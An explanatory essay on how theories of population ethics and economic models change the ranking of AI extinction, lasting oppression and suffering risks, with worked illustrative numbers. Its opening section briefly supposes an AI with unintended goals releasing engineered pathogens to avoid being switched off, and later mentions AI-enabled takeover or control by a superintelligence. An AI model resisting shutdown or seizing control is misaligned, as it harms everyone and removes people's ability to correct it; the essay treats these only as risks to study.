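# How Population Ethics Changes the Ranking of AI Risks

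## Three kinds of AI catastrophe, and the theories that rank them

Advanced AI could kill everyone, leave people alive under lasting oppression, or cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. A foundation or government with a fixed budget may be able to reduce only one of these risks by a worthwhile amount. Which one it should choose depends largely on forecasting and engineering, but also on whether it is good in itself for more happy people to exist. People who think it is will see the loss of all future generations as most of what makes extinction bad. Those who disagree may see extinction as eight billion early deaths, terrible in the same way as other mass deaths.

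Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with how to compare futures that contain different people or different numbers of people.

### The three risks, and existential risk

Extinction risk here means the chance that all humans die because of AI. For example, a company could train a system that plans better than any human organisation, and the training could give it goals that nobody intended. The system could then release engineered pathogens to stop people from switching it off.

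Oppression risk is the chance that people survive but live for a very long time under bad rule or without control of their future. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most people from then on live in very poor conditions. AI could give such a regime soldiers that never refuse an order and enough surveillance to monitor every citizen, both of which past dictators lacked. AI systems might also run the economy and the state by themselves, without a human dictator, and leave people well fed but powerless.

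Suffering risk, or s-risk, is the chance of suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far, whether in humans, animals or digital minds (software that can feel, if such a thing is possible). *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, refers to suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Ordinary competition might cause this without anyone intending it, if firms could copy a digital worker billions of times at almost no cost and the copies turned out to suffer while they worked.

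These outcomes can coincide. A regime that tortured people on a vast enough scale would be both an oppression catastrophe and a suffering catastrophe. The distinction is still useful because theories of population ethics disagree about what is bad in each.

Existential risk is a broader term for the chance of losing most of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or another lasting bad outcome. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts such catastrophes by whether they lock in a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation continues in a terrible form. The term therefore includes lasting oppression. Suffering risks only partly overlap with existential risks. A future of almost nothing but misery would clearly be both a suffering catastrophe and an existential one. But a civilisation of trillions of flourishing people could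 also contain, in some neglected part, more agony than all of history so far, which would be a suffering catastrophe but not obviously an existential one.

The broader term, "existential catastrophe", raises two difficulties that matter for the ranking. First, people living through an AI-assisted takeover could not know whether it was permanent, so Greaves leans towards defining an existential catastrophe by the expected value it destroys rather than by how history turns out. Second, Greaves counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. This picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad, which, as Greaves acknowledges, depends on population ethics and on how much suffering weighs against happiness. Someone who thinks extinction is no great loss would still want a word for permanent totalitarian takeover,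 but could not define it this way. So anyone who sets out to "reduce existential risk" has already taken a position on some of the disputed questions.

### The total view and its impersonal rivals

Parfit, in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, sorts comparisons between outcomes by whether the same people would exist in both and whether the same number would. When a hospital decides which of two patients to treat first, the same people exist either way, and most ethical theories were built for cases like that. Extinction and survival differ in how many people exist, and Parfit thinks different-number cases raise the hardest questions. A free future and an oppressed one may have the same number of people but, for reasons explained below, almost entirely different people.

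The simplest theory that covers all these cases is the total view, on which the best future is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. If *n* people ever live, and their average lifetime wellbeing is *w*, the value of that future is *n* × *w*. Wellbeing here measures how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. Zero is the threshold at which a life becomes worth living, so lives above it add to the sum and lives below it subtract. An extra good life therefore makes things better no matter who lives it or when. Nick Bostrom uses this premise in his astronomical waste argument for making the prevention of extinction the top priority.

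Its main problem is the repugnant conclusion. Ryberg (2019), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, quotes Parfit's original statement of it. However well ten billion or more people live, a big enough population whose lives are only just worth living would be better still. For example, ten billion lives at a wellbeing of 100 add up to one trillion, while two trillion lives at a wellbeing of 1 add up to two trillion, so the second population counts as better.

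Most moral philosophers still share Parfit's reaction to the repugnant conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. Greaves's survey of the field, *Population axiology*, cites two who do not, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, who argue that the feeling of repugnance comes from distorting biases. Another reason to accept the conclusion comes from impossibility theorems, which several philosophers have proved since the 1980s. Each theorem takes a short list of conditions that almost everyone finds compelling and shows that no theory can meet all of them. Every list includes avoiding the repugnant conclusion or some close relative of it, so anyone who accepts the conclusion escapes all the theorems, while anyone who rejects it must give up some other condition.

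Two other impersonal theories are meant to avoid it. On the average view, the best future is the one with the highest average wellbeing, so adding a happy child makes things worse if everyone else is happier still. On a critical-level view, an extra life makes things better only if its wellbeing exceeds a fixed level above zero. Both views imply the "sadistic conclusion" that it can be better to add some people whose lives are not worth living than to add others whose lives are. The average view implies this because many mildly good lives can lower the average more than a few miserable ones.

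### Making people happy and making happy people

All the theories so far treat people somewhat like containers whose contents are summed or averaged. The philosopher Jan Narveson thought this got the point of morality backwards. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) defended utilitarianism against the charge that it obliges people to have as many happy children as they can. Narveson took the utilitarian principle to mean that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, which implies nothing about how many people there should be.

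In Narveson's example, the king of Fervia announces that the Fervians will soon be happier because a city of extremely happy Martians is joining the country. Average happiness does rise, but only because the Martians now count as Fervians, and no existing Fervian is any happier. Narveson argued that a happy birth raises the general happiness in the same empty sense. The parents and other people may benefit, but the child cannot be happier *as a result of* coming into existence, because there is no earlier or alternative state of the child to compare.

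In 1973 Narveson summed this up in a slogan that the field still repeats: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005) calls the underlying idea "the intuition of neutrality" and considers it the most common intuition on the subject. Broome shares the intuition but has argued at length that it is false. Theories built on the slogan, called person-affecting views, give weight to making people better off but none, in itself, to adding happy people.

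Few people are equally neutral about creating miserable lives. Narveson (1967) argued that a couple who can foresee that their child would have a painful inherited disease all its life have a duty not to conceive it. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, gave this pair of judgments about happy and miserable lives its usual name, the Asymmetry. It holds that we have a strong moral reason not to create a life that would be worse than no life at all, but little or no reason to create a life because it would be worth living.

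The Asymmetry is hard to explain. McMahan argued against Narveson that if coming into existence cannot benefit the happy child, because there is nothing to compare its life with, then by the same reasoning it cannot harm the miserable child either. Some critics go further and say that the two halves are inconsistent, and philosophers have devised several theories of the Asymmetry in reply. Many people who find the slogan attractive mean it to apply only to lives worth living and would count future misery at full weight, which matters for how they rank AI risks.

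### The non-identity problem

Person-affecting views face a puzzle about identity that doesn't depend on misery. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, and conception at a slightly different moment would almost certainly have produced somebody else. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit (1984) based an argument about what we owe future generations on this fact.

Suppose that a community can either conserve its natural resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse after that. The choice also affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. These effects spread, so after two centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed under the other policy. The people in the depleted world have harder lives than other people would have had under conservation, but their lives are still worth living,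 and under conservation they would never have existed. So depletion is worse for nobody, and if a choice can be bad only by being bad for someone, choosing depletion is not bad.

Hardly anyone can believe that, though a few philosophers accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that one of them, David Boonin, argues that our sense of wrongdoing comes from confusing this odd case with the ordinary one, where somebody has usually made people with hard lives worse off. The encyclopedia responds that philosophers have clearly understood the distinction for decades and still think depletion is wrong.

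The same puzzle applies to AI policy. Within a few generations, a dictatorship that seized power with the help of AI would rule only over people whose parents had met and conceived them under the dictatorship. If the takeover had failed, other people would have lived instead. If the lives of those under the dictatorship are still worth living, none of them can say that the takeover left them worse off.

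### Narrow and wide views

A narrow person-affecting view counts only particular people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Any large decision about AI changes who is conceived later, so hardly anyone in the further future meets that condition. The published models that use a narrow view count only people alive today.

In a case that Greaves labels "future bliss or hell", two possible futures contain equally many people, none of whom is alive yet. Everyone has a blissful life in one future and a hellish life in the other. A theory that counts only present people has to rank the two as equally good, which Greaves calls obviously absurd. The case bears on AI because a suffering catastrophe might begin only after everyone now living has died.

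Not all philosophers who use the word "narrow" accept this result. In McMahan's sense, an act is open to objection only if it leaves some particular person worse off, but that person may be someone not yet born. If coming into existence can be a harm, a miserable person two hundred years from now has a complaint, even though a happy person who never came to exist has none. McMahan's version therefore supports the Asymmetry, unlike the version that counts only people alive today. The two can agree about extinction and still disagree completely about suffering risk.

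A wide person-affecting view, as used here, considers how well later people fare, whoever they turn out to be, but gives no value to increasing their number. This resolves the depletion case, because the people who live after two centuries fare worse under one policy than under the other, and the view counts this even though they are different people. It differs from the version McMahan calls "broad", on which bringing a happy person into existence can count as a benefit to that person.

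The wide view has a problem comparing outcomes with different numbers of people. Greaves sets out the argument, which Broome devised. Suppose we could add the same person to a world at a wellbeing of either 5 or 100. If adding a person is neutral, and "neutral" means that the result is exactly as good as before, then both resulting worlds are as good as the original, and therefore as good as each other. But the person is better off at 100. A view that counts only people alive today avoids the contradiction because, on that view, neither 5 nor 100 is the better outcome. The wide view can't avoid it this way, because its purpose is to take account of how well later people fare.

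Defenders of person-affecting views have developed two ways out, neither of which is generally accepted. One is to hold that worlds with different populations are often not comparable, so the world with the extra person is neither better than the original, nor worse, nor equally good. Applied consistently, this rules out saying that a world is worse when one extra birth turns everyone else's life from bliss to hell. The other is to let the ranking of two outcomes depend on which other options are available, which critics find arbitrary.

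### Badness, likelihood and what effort can change

Even with a settled answer in population ethics, a funder would not know where to spend. The good a programme does is roughly the badness of the outcome it guards against multiplied by how much it lowers the probability of that outcome. That reduction depends on how likely the outcome was to begin with and how far effort can change its likelihood. If a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and a programme would remove one hundredth of that chance, the probability falls by a tenth of a percentage point. The same proportional reduction in a 1 per cent risk of an equally bad outcome would do a tenth as much good.

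These factors can conflict. A funder might think extinction ten times as bad as lasting oppression. Suppose a given sum could lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, or the chance of oppression by one in fifty million. The reduction in the chance of oppression is twenty times as large, which more than makes up for extinction being ten times as bad, so the funder should spend the money on preventing oppression.

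Population ethics bears directly only on how bad a catastrophe would be, not on whether an AI system would seek power or whether safety research works. How bad it would be also depends on facts about the future, such as how many people would otherwise have lived and how well. Published claims often mix these ethical and factual questions. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that suffering risks are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability. The severity claim depends on how one weighs misery against the absence of happy lives, but the probability claim does not, so a reader can accept either without the other. They also claim that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) could help prevent suffering risks as well as cause them, which is a claim about what effort can change.

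### An illustration with invented numbers

A small example with invented numbers makes it possible to apply each theory to the same facts. The unit is one year of good life for one person. Eight billion people are alive today, and each has 40 good years left. A trillion later people will exist, but only if civilisation continues. About that many people would be born in ten thousand years if the population stayed at its current size and people lived to eighty. The figures in the literature on space settlement are far larger.

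| Future | Value to each person alive today | Number of later people | Value of each later life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 40 | 1 trillion | 50 |
| Extinction | 0 | none | none |
| Oppression | 20 | 1 trillion | 5 |
| Suffering | 40 | 1 trillion | −50 |

In the extinction scenario, the living lose the rest of their lives and no one is born after them. In the oppression scenario, the living lose half the value of their remaining years. The suffering scenario doesn't affect the living, but everyone born later has a life as bad as a life in the good future is good. The trillion later people in any one of these futures are different individuals from the trillion in any other, which gives rise to the non-identity problem.

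Some of these choices are contestable. A real suffering catastrophe would probably spare some later people and might well harm people alive now. The figure of 5 for a life under oppression means that life is barely worth living. A crueller regime could lower the value below zero, and oppression would then differ from the suffering future only in degree on this scale.

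## The total view: why extinction has been ranked first

On the total view, each of the four futures in the table is worth the sum of everything in it. In the good future, people alive today contribute 0.32 trillion units and later people contribute 50 trillion, for a total of 50.32 trillion. A catastrophe is as bad as the amount by which it reduces this total. Amounts below are in trillions of units.

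| Future | People alive today | Later people | Total | Loss compared with the good future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 0.32 | 50 | 50.32 | none |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.32 |
| Oppression | 0.16 | 5 | 5.16 | 45.16 |
| Suffering | 0.32 | −50 | −49.68 | 100 |

On the total view, the suffering future is worse than extinction, because it loses the same 50 trillion units of good life and adds 50 trillion units of misery. A funder who holds this view should put extinction first only if the same effort can cut its probability about twice as much as that of the suffering future. If effort can cut the probabilities of extinction and oppression by the same amount, extinction ranks slightly higher, but that depends on how bad life under the regime is. The loss from oppression would fall to 20.16 trillion if an oppressed life were worth 30 instead of 5, and would rise to 55.16 trillion,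 more than the loss from extinction, if it were worth −5.

In these sums, the remaining years of people alive today make up less than 1 per cent of what extinction destroys. The sums leave out any AI systems that might outlive humanity and have good lives.

### The case for putting extinction first

Many writers who count future lives as the total view does have nonetheless treated extinction as the main outcome to prevent. One reason is that they were often comparing it with disasters from which humanity would recover. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) quotes the best-known example, a 1984 passage in which Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed that the difference between the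 two wars was "very much greater", because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole possible history were a day, he wrote, what has happened so far would be "only a fraction of a second".

The illustration gives the same answer. Killing 99 per cent of people now removes 0.317 trillion units. Killing the last 1 per cent removes 0.003 trillion in their own lost years, plus the 50 trillion of everyone who would have come after them, so the second step is about 158 times as bad as the first. This assumes that if the 1 per cent survived, their descendants would still eventually number a trillion.

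Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) extended the argument to space. He estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10^23 biological humans at a time, or about 10^38 human lives per century if minds ran on computers. Every century of delay in settling space loses that many possible lives, but Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent or less of what could be achieved, whereas an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, postponing advanced AI for fifty years would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by five-millionths of a percentage point.

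The 2013 paper reaches a similar result without space travel or digital minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 more lives. One-millionth of one percent of that is 100 million lives. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. The rule also covers permanent stagnation and a technologically advanced but "dismally and irremediably flawed" future, which he considers comparable to extinction in seriousness. It is rather coarse, since someone who followed it in the illustration would treat losses of 45, 50 and 100 trillion as the same.

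*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) applies this reasoning to the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society should spend its money. The version of strong longtermism it mainly defends is that, in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next hundred years or so. An obvious objection is that the effects of any present action will fade. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the world has some "persistent states", which tend to last for an extremely long time once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, and a takeover by AI or a dictatorship that AI entrenches could be another.

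They then estimate how many lives $100 would save in expectation under three assumptions about the number of future people. For comparison, $100 spent on malaria bed nets saves about 0.025 lives in the near future.

| Use of $100 | 10^24 future people | 10^18 future people | 10^14 future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
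| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the smallest estimate of the number of future lives, only the AI work is more cost-effective than bed nets, and the AI figures have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. The AI figures also cover takeovers and dictatorships that leave people alive, so they do not support extinction work in particular. MacAskill has since argued that improving the future if humanity survives may be worth more than making survival more likely.

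The estimates apply to the next $100 spent, not to every $100 after it. Greaves and MacAskill say they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on such work.

### What survival is worth when other dangers remain

Each of these calculations multiplies a small change in probability by a very large number of future people. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the multiplication, and he does so while granting the total view for the sake of argument. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century has the same value *v* if humanity survives it, the risk of existential catastrophe is the same *r* in every century, and every such catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then

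*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk of extinction is 20 per cent per century, but nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival secures this century's value, *v*, and gives humanity a chance at all the later ones, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. These add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

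*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of a given proportional cut in this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. When risk is high, the cut adds more to the chance of survival, but survival is worth less because humanity will probably die out soon afterwards. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent is therefore worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent. Even eliminating this century's risk gains no more than one century's worth of value.

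An absolute cut of *f* in risk is worth *fv*/*r*, so a fall from 20 to 19 per cent is worth a tenth as much as a fall from 2 to 1 per cent. The gap between high and low risk widens if later centuries are more valuable. If the second century is worth twice the first, the third three times, and so on, a 10 per cent proportional cut is worth half as much as the first century when the risk is 20 per cent, and 50 times as much as the first century when the risk is 0.2 per cent. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* suggests that many people who argue about the size of existential risk may have been helping their opponents. Those who say that risk is high weaken the case for reducing it, unless they can also show that it will soon fall.

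These formulas greatly reduce the earlier figures. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by one-millionth of a percentage point is worth about 50 lives on Bostrom's Earthbound assumptions, rather than 100 million. With 10 billion lives per century, the same formula gives 0.05 lives per $100 for the AI work in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate. That is still twice as good as bed nets, but a much smaller advantage than before.

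A second paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), explains the missing lives. Bostrom's calculation works only for cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point in the next billion years. People today can mostly affect period risk, the chance that one happens in this century or the next few. Over *N* centuries, a period risk of *r* produces a cumulative risk of 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*, which is very close to certainty when *N* is ten million. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to fall to about two in a million per century. Common estimates for this century are around 100,000 times higher. The reduction Bostrom describes as tiny would therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk in every century.

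A related mistake is to ignore background risk, the risk from everything other than the danger in question. Thorstad examines a published estimate of the cost of lowering the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1 per cent. One version puts it at $18 to $50 per year of life saved, assuming that humanity will otherwise survive for a million years. But people who escape a pandemic may still die in some other catastrophe. With a total risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers pandemic risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best work in global health costs about $100 per year of life saved. The value of preventing an AI catastrophe would fall for the same reason if engineered pandemics and nuclear war remained just as dangerous afterwards.

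### Will the danger pass?

The main reply is that risk will not stay high. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, which writers usually trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is passing through a few dangerous centuries and will be fairly safe if it survives them. Suppose the danger lasts *N* centuries at risk *r* and then falls to a much lower level. A proportional cut of *f* in this century's risk now has a second benefit, worth

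*fr* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*,

where *V* is the value of a future that starts out safe. The first factor is the gain in the chance of surviving this century, and the second is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones. Thorstad calculates the total benefit of a 10 per cent cut from a starting risk of 20 per cent, measured in centuries of present value.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
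|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 per cent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 per cent | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The astronomical values return only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad doubts both. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would cut risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until risk approaches zero. Thorstad calls this probably the best argument for the hypothesis. He objects that consumption drives risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas most people who worry about extinction worry about technology, and that the model assumes societies spend the best possible amount on safety. Settling other planets would protect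 people from asteroids, but Ord estimates all natural risks at one in ten thousand this century, out of a total existential risk of one in six.

These are good reasons to doubt the hypothesis but not to dismiss it, and even a modest chance that it is true greatly raises the expected value of reducing risk. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance to the most favourable case in the table, and otherwise expects constant risk, should value the 10 per cent cut at about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century under the constant-risk model alone.

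Thorstad also sets aside the possibility most relevant here, that AI itself ends the time of perils, perhaps by placing civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. If that happened, surviving the arrival of advanced AI would secure a very long future. But the same power could protect a terrible regime. Greaves and MacAskill think control by a superintelligence could last as long as civilisation does.

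Background risk can change the ranking of the three AI risks, but only if some outcomes are more durable than others. Thorstad's models cannot show this because they treat every catastrophe as extinction. If other dangers threaten all the futures equally, so that on average only a tenth of the trillion later people ever live, the suffering future is still about twice as bad as extinction. If instead a free civilisation faces those dangers while a locked-in suffering regime is safe from them, preventing extinction is worth 5.32 trillion units and preventing the suffering future is worth 55 trillion. In both cases, background risk weakens the case for extinction work compared with bed nets.

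### Would humanity recover from a smaller catastrophe?

Parfit assumes that the survivors of a war that killed 99 per cent of people would eventually rebuild the population. If the population instead stayed 99 per cent smaller for good, the loss from the war would be 49.8 trillion units in the illustration. Killing the remaining 1 per cent would add only 0.5 trillion, so the greater difference would be between peace and the war that killed 99 per cent, which is the answer Parfit said most people give.

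Whether populations recover depends on how many children the survivors choose to have. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, compare three models:

- In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster each survivor has more land and income, so families grow until the old numbers return.
- In a model where social norms set the size of families, survivors have as many children as before. If half the population dies, the population stays half as large until the norms change.
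- In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic account of modern fertility, survivors can afford more children but also earn higher wages, which makes time spent on raising children more costly. With standard parameter values, populations partly recover from losses below about 13 per cent. Larger losses grow over time.

Only the Malthusian model, which economists generally consider a poor description of modern fertility, supports Parfit's assumption. Recovery looks even less likely when a disaster destroys property along with people. If a war killed half the population and destroyed half the capital, wages and wealth per person would stay the same, and economic models would predict no baby boom.

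A permanent halving of the population is only about half as bad as extinction. Alexandrie and Eden argue that preventing it can be just as cost-effective. They assume that governments already guard against each disaster in proportion to the number of living people it would kill. This would leave cheaper opportunities to prevent the smaller disaster, so a given sum would cut its probability by twice as much. Their result therefore depends on an assumption about governments as well as on the population models.

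They also describe a way to enlarge the future population without preventing any catastrophe. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If this permanently increased the population by the same proportion, and 10^24 people were yet to come, spending $100 this way would add 275 billion future lives. That is over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemics, but about a quarter of their figure for AI.

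It is hard to put much weight on this number, and Alexandrie and Eden do not ask readers to take it literally. An estimate of 10^24 people relies on space settlement or digital minds, and today's relationship between wages and family size probably would not hold for either. Alexandrie and Eden also note that AI could bring Malthusian conditions back if machine labour grew until it ran short of energy or land. Recovery would then be likely, and extinction would again be far worse than other disasters that reduce the population.

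Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. With 30 billion later people instead of a trillion, the losses in the illustration are 1.82 trillion units for extinction, 1.51 trillion for oppression and 3 trillion for suffering. The order stays the same, but the share of the extinction loss that falls on people alive today rises to about 18 per cent.

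### Average views in a large universe

All these arguments assume that the value of a future is the sum of the value of the lives in it. The average view denies this, but Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that the average view behaves much like an additive theory if enough other beings exist whom the choice does not affect. The number of people in the future can then still be important on the average view.

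Suppose that this background population has *Z* members with an average wellbeing of *z*, and that survival would add *F* people with an average of *w*. Overall average wellbeing then rises by

*F*(*w* − *z*)/(*Z* + *F*).

When *Z* is much larger than *F*, the denominator is almost fixed, so the rise is close to proportional to *F*. Doubling the number of future people therefore makes survival about twice as valuable. In effect, the average view becomes a critical-level view whose critical level is the average wellbeing of the background population.

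The background population could be very large, because it includes every being with wellbeing that has ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that mammals alone have numbered about 7 × 10^17 since the dinosaurs died out. Their example has 10 billion people alive today and 10^17 future people, and it compares survival with a 50 per cent rise in the present generation's wellbeing. On the average view, survival is about twice as valuable as the rise with no background population, about 4,000 times as valuable with a background of 10^13 beings at a wellbeing of zero, and about 40 million times as valuable with a background of 10^20.

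A defender of the average view could refuse to count dead animals because nobody can affect them now. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better, and that it can lead two people with the same values and information to work against each other at different times. A defender could also give simpler animals less weight. But even if each mammal counts only in proportion to its lifespan and its number of cortical neurons, the background population is still equivalent to about 20 trillion humans. With a background that large, the average view gives survival a great deal of weight, though it does not match an additive theory when the future population is far larger.

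Similar results hold for theories on which extra lives add less and less value, and for several egalitarian theories. Some of the egalitarian theories come to resemble prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On these theories, if the background average is near zero, a life at −50 subtracts more value than a life at 50 adds, so the suffering future becomes more than twice as bad as extinction.

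The average wellbeing of the background population is a guess, however, and it can change the order of the three risks. Tarsney and Thomas think it may be close to zero, or slightly below, if most of the background consists of small wild animals with short lives. The average view would then rank the outcomes in the illustration roughly as the total view does. If most of the background consists of flourishing alien civilisations, the critical level could be much higher. At a level of 10, and leaving aside people alive today, the loss would be 40 trillion units for extinction, 45 trillion for oppression and 100 trillion for suffering. Oppression would then be worse than extinction, because lives worth 5 would lower the average. These results do not extend to person-affecting views, however large the background population is.

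## Counting only people alive today: how much to spend on AI risk

A narrow person-affecting view counts only people alive today. This removes the trillion later people from the illustration and leaves only the loss to the eight billion people living now. Amounts are in trillions of years of good life.

| Future | Loss on the total view | Loss counting only people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 50.32 | 0.32 |
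| Oppression | 45.16 | 0.16 |
| Suffering | 100 | 0 |

Extinction now ranks first, but it has less than a hundredth of the weight it has on the total view. Oppression is half as bad, so a funder should work on it instead only if the same effort would reduce its probability by more than twice as much. Oppression would be worse than extinction if the regime made the remaining years of people alive today worse than no life at all. The suffering future has no weight because all its victims are born later. Greaves's "bliss or hell" case is a reason to reject any view with that result, but this view is still useful as a test. If extinction risk merits large spending even on this view, the case for that spending doesn't depend on any premise about future generations.

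The figure of 0.32 trillion is about right. Gregory Lewis's 2018 essay *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* started from 7.6 billion people with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each would lose 32.5 years on average, for a total of 247 billion life-years. If extinction came twenty years from now, people alive today would lose roughly half as many years, since they would already have lived the other half. Such a delay hardly matters on the total view, but someone who counts only people alive today should care much more about near-term dangers than distant ones.

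### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is called the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use about $10 million.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies this figure to AI. He reasons that a person whose life is worth $10 million should pay 1 per cent of that, or $100,000, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of dying. This is more than a year of American GDP per person, about $85,000, but the payment protects all the remaining years of a life, perhaps 40 or more, so it can be spread out. If the danger arrives within the next twenty years, $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5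 per cent of GDP. Jones considers a 1 per cent risk conservative, and cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans responded by cutting back their economic activity, which reduced GDP by nearly 4 per cent. If they would give up that much in response to a 0.3 per cent risk, a similar sacrifice for AI does not look excessive. Jones accepts that the comparison is only suggestive. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount. Staying at home also protected people directly, while spending on AI safety protects them only if the research works.

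### Jones's model and its results

The model makes the effectiveness of spending explicit. A typical person divides income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or does not. The person should keep spending on safety until the last dollar of consumption given up is worth exactly as much as the extra chance of surviving that it buys. Jones rearranges this condition as

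*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*,

where *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. The term *η* measures effectiveness. It is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones first tries values meant as lower bounds: 0.01 for *η*, 1 per cent for *δ*, and 180 for *v*, which is $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000. Their product is 1.8 per cent, so spending nearly 2 per cent of GDP would be justified.

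The full model's baseline assumes that the risk without any spending is 1 per cent over ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and further spending has diminishing returns. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Scenario | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
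|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

In the last row, Jones adds one generation as large as the present population and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of an average living person. This triples what is at stake, but spending rises less than twofold because baseline spending already removes two-thirds of the risk that spending can remove.

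Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen parameter values, including risks anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. When only people alive today counted, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of runs and zero in 33 per cent, usually because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. Including one future generation raised the average to 18.4 per cent and reduced the proportion of runs with no spending to 15 per cent.

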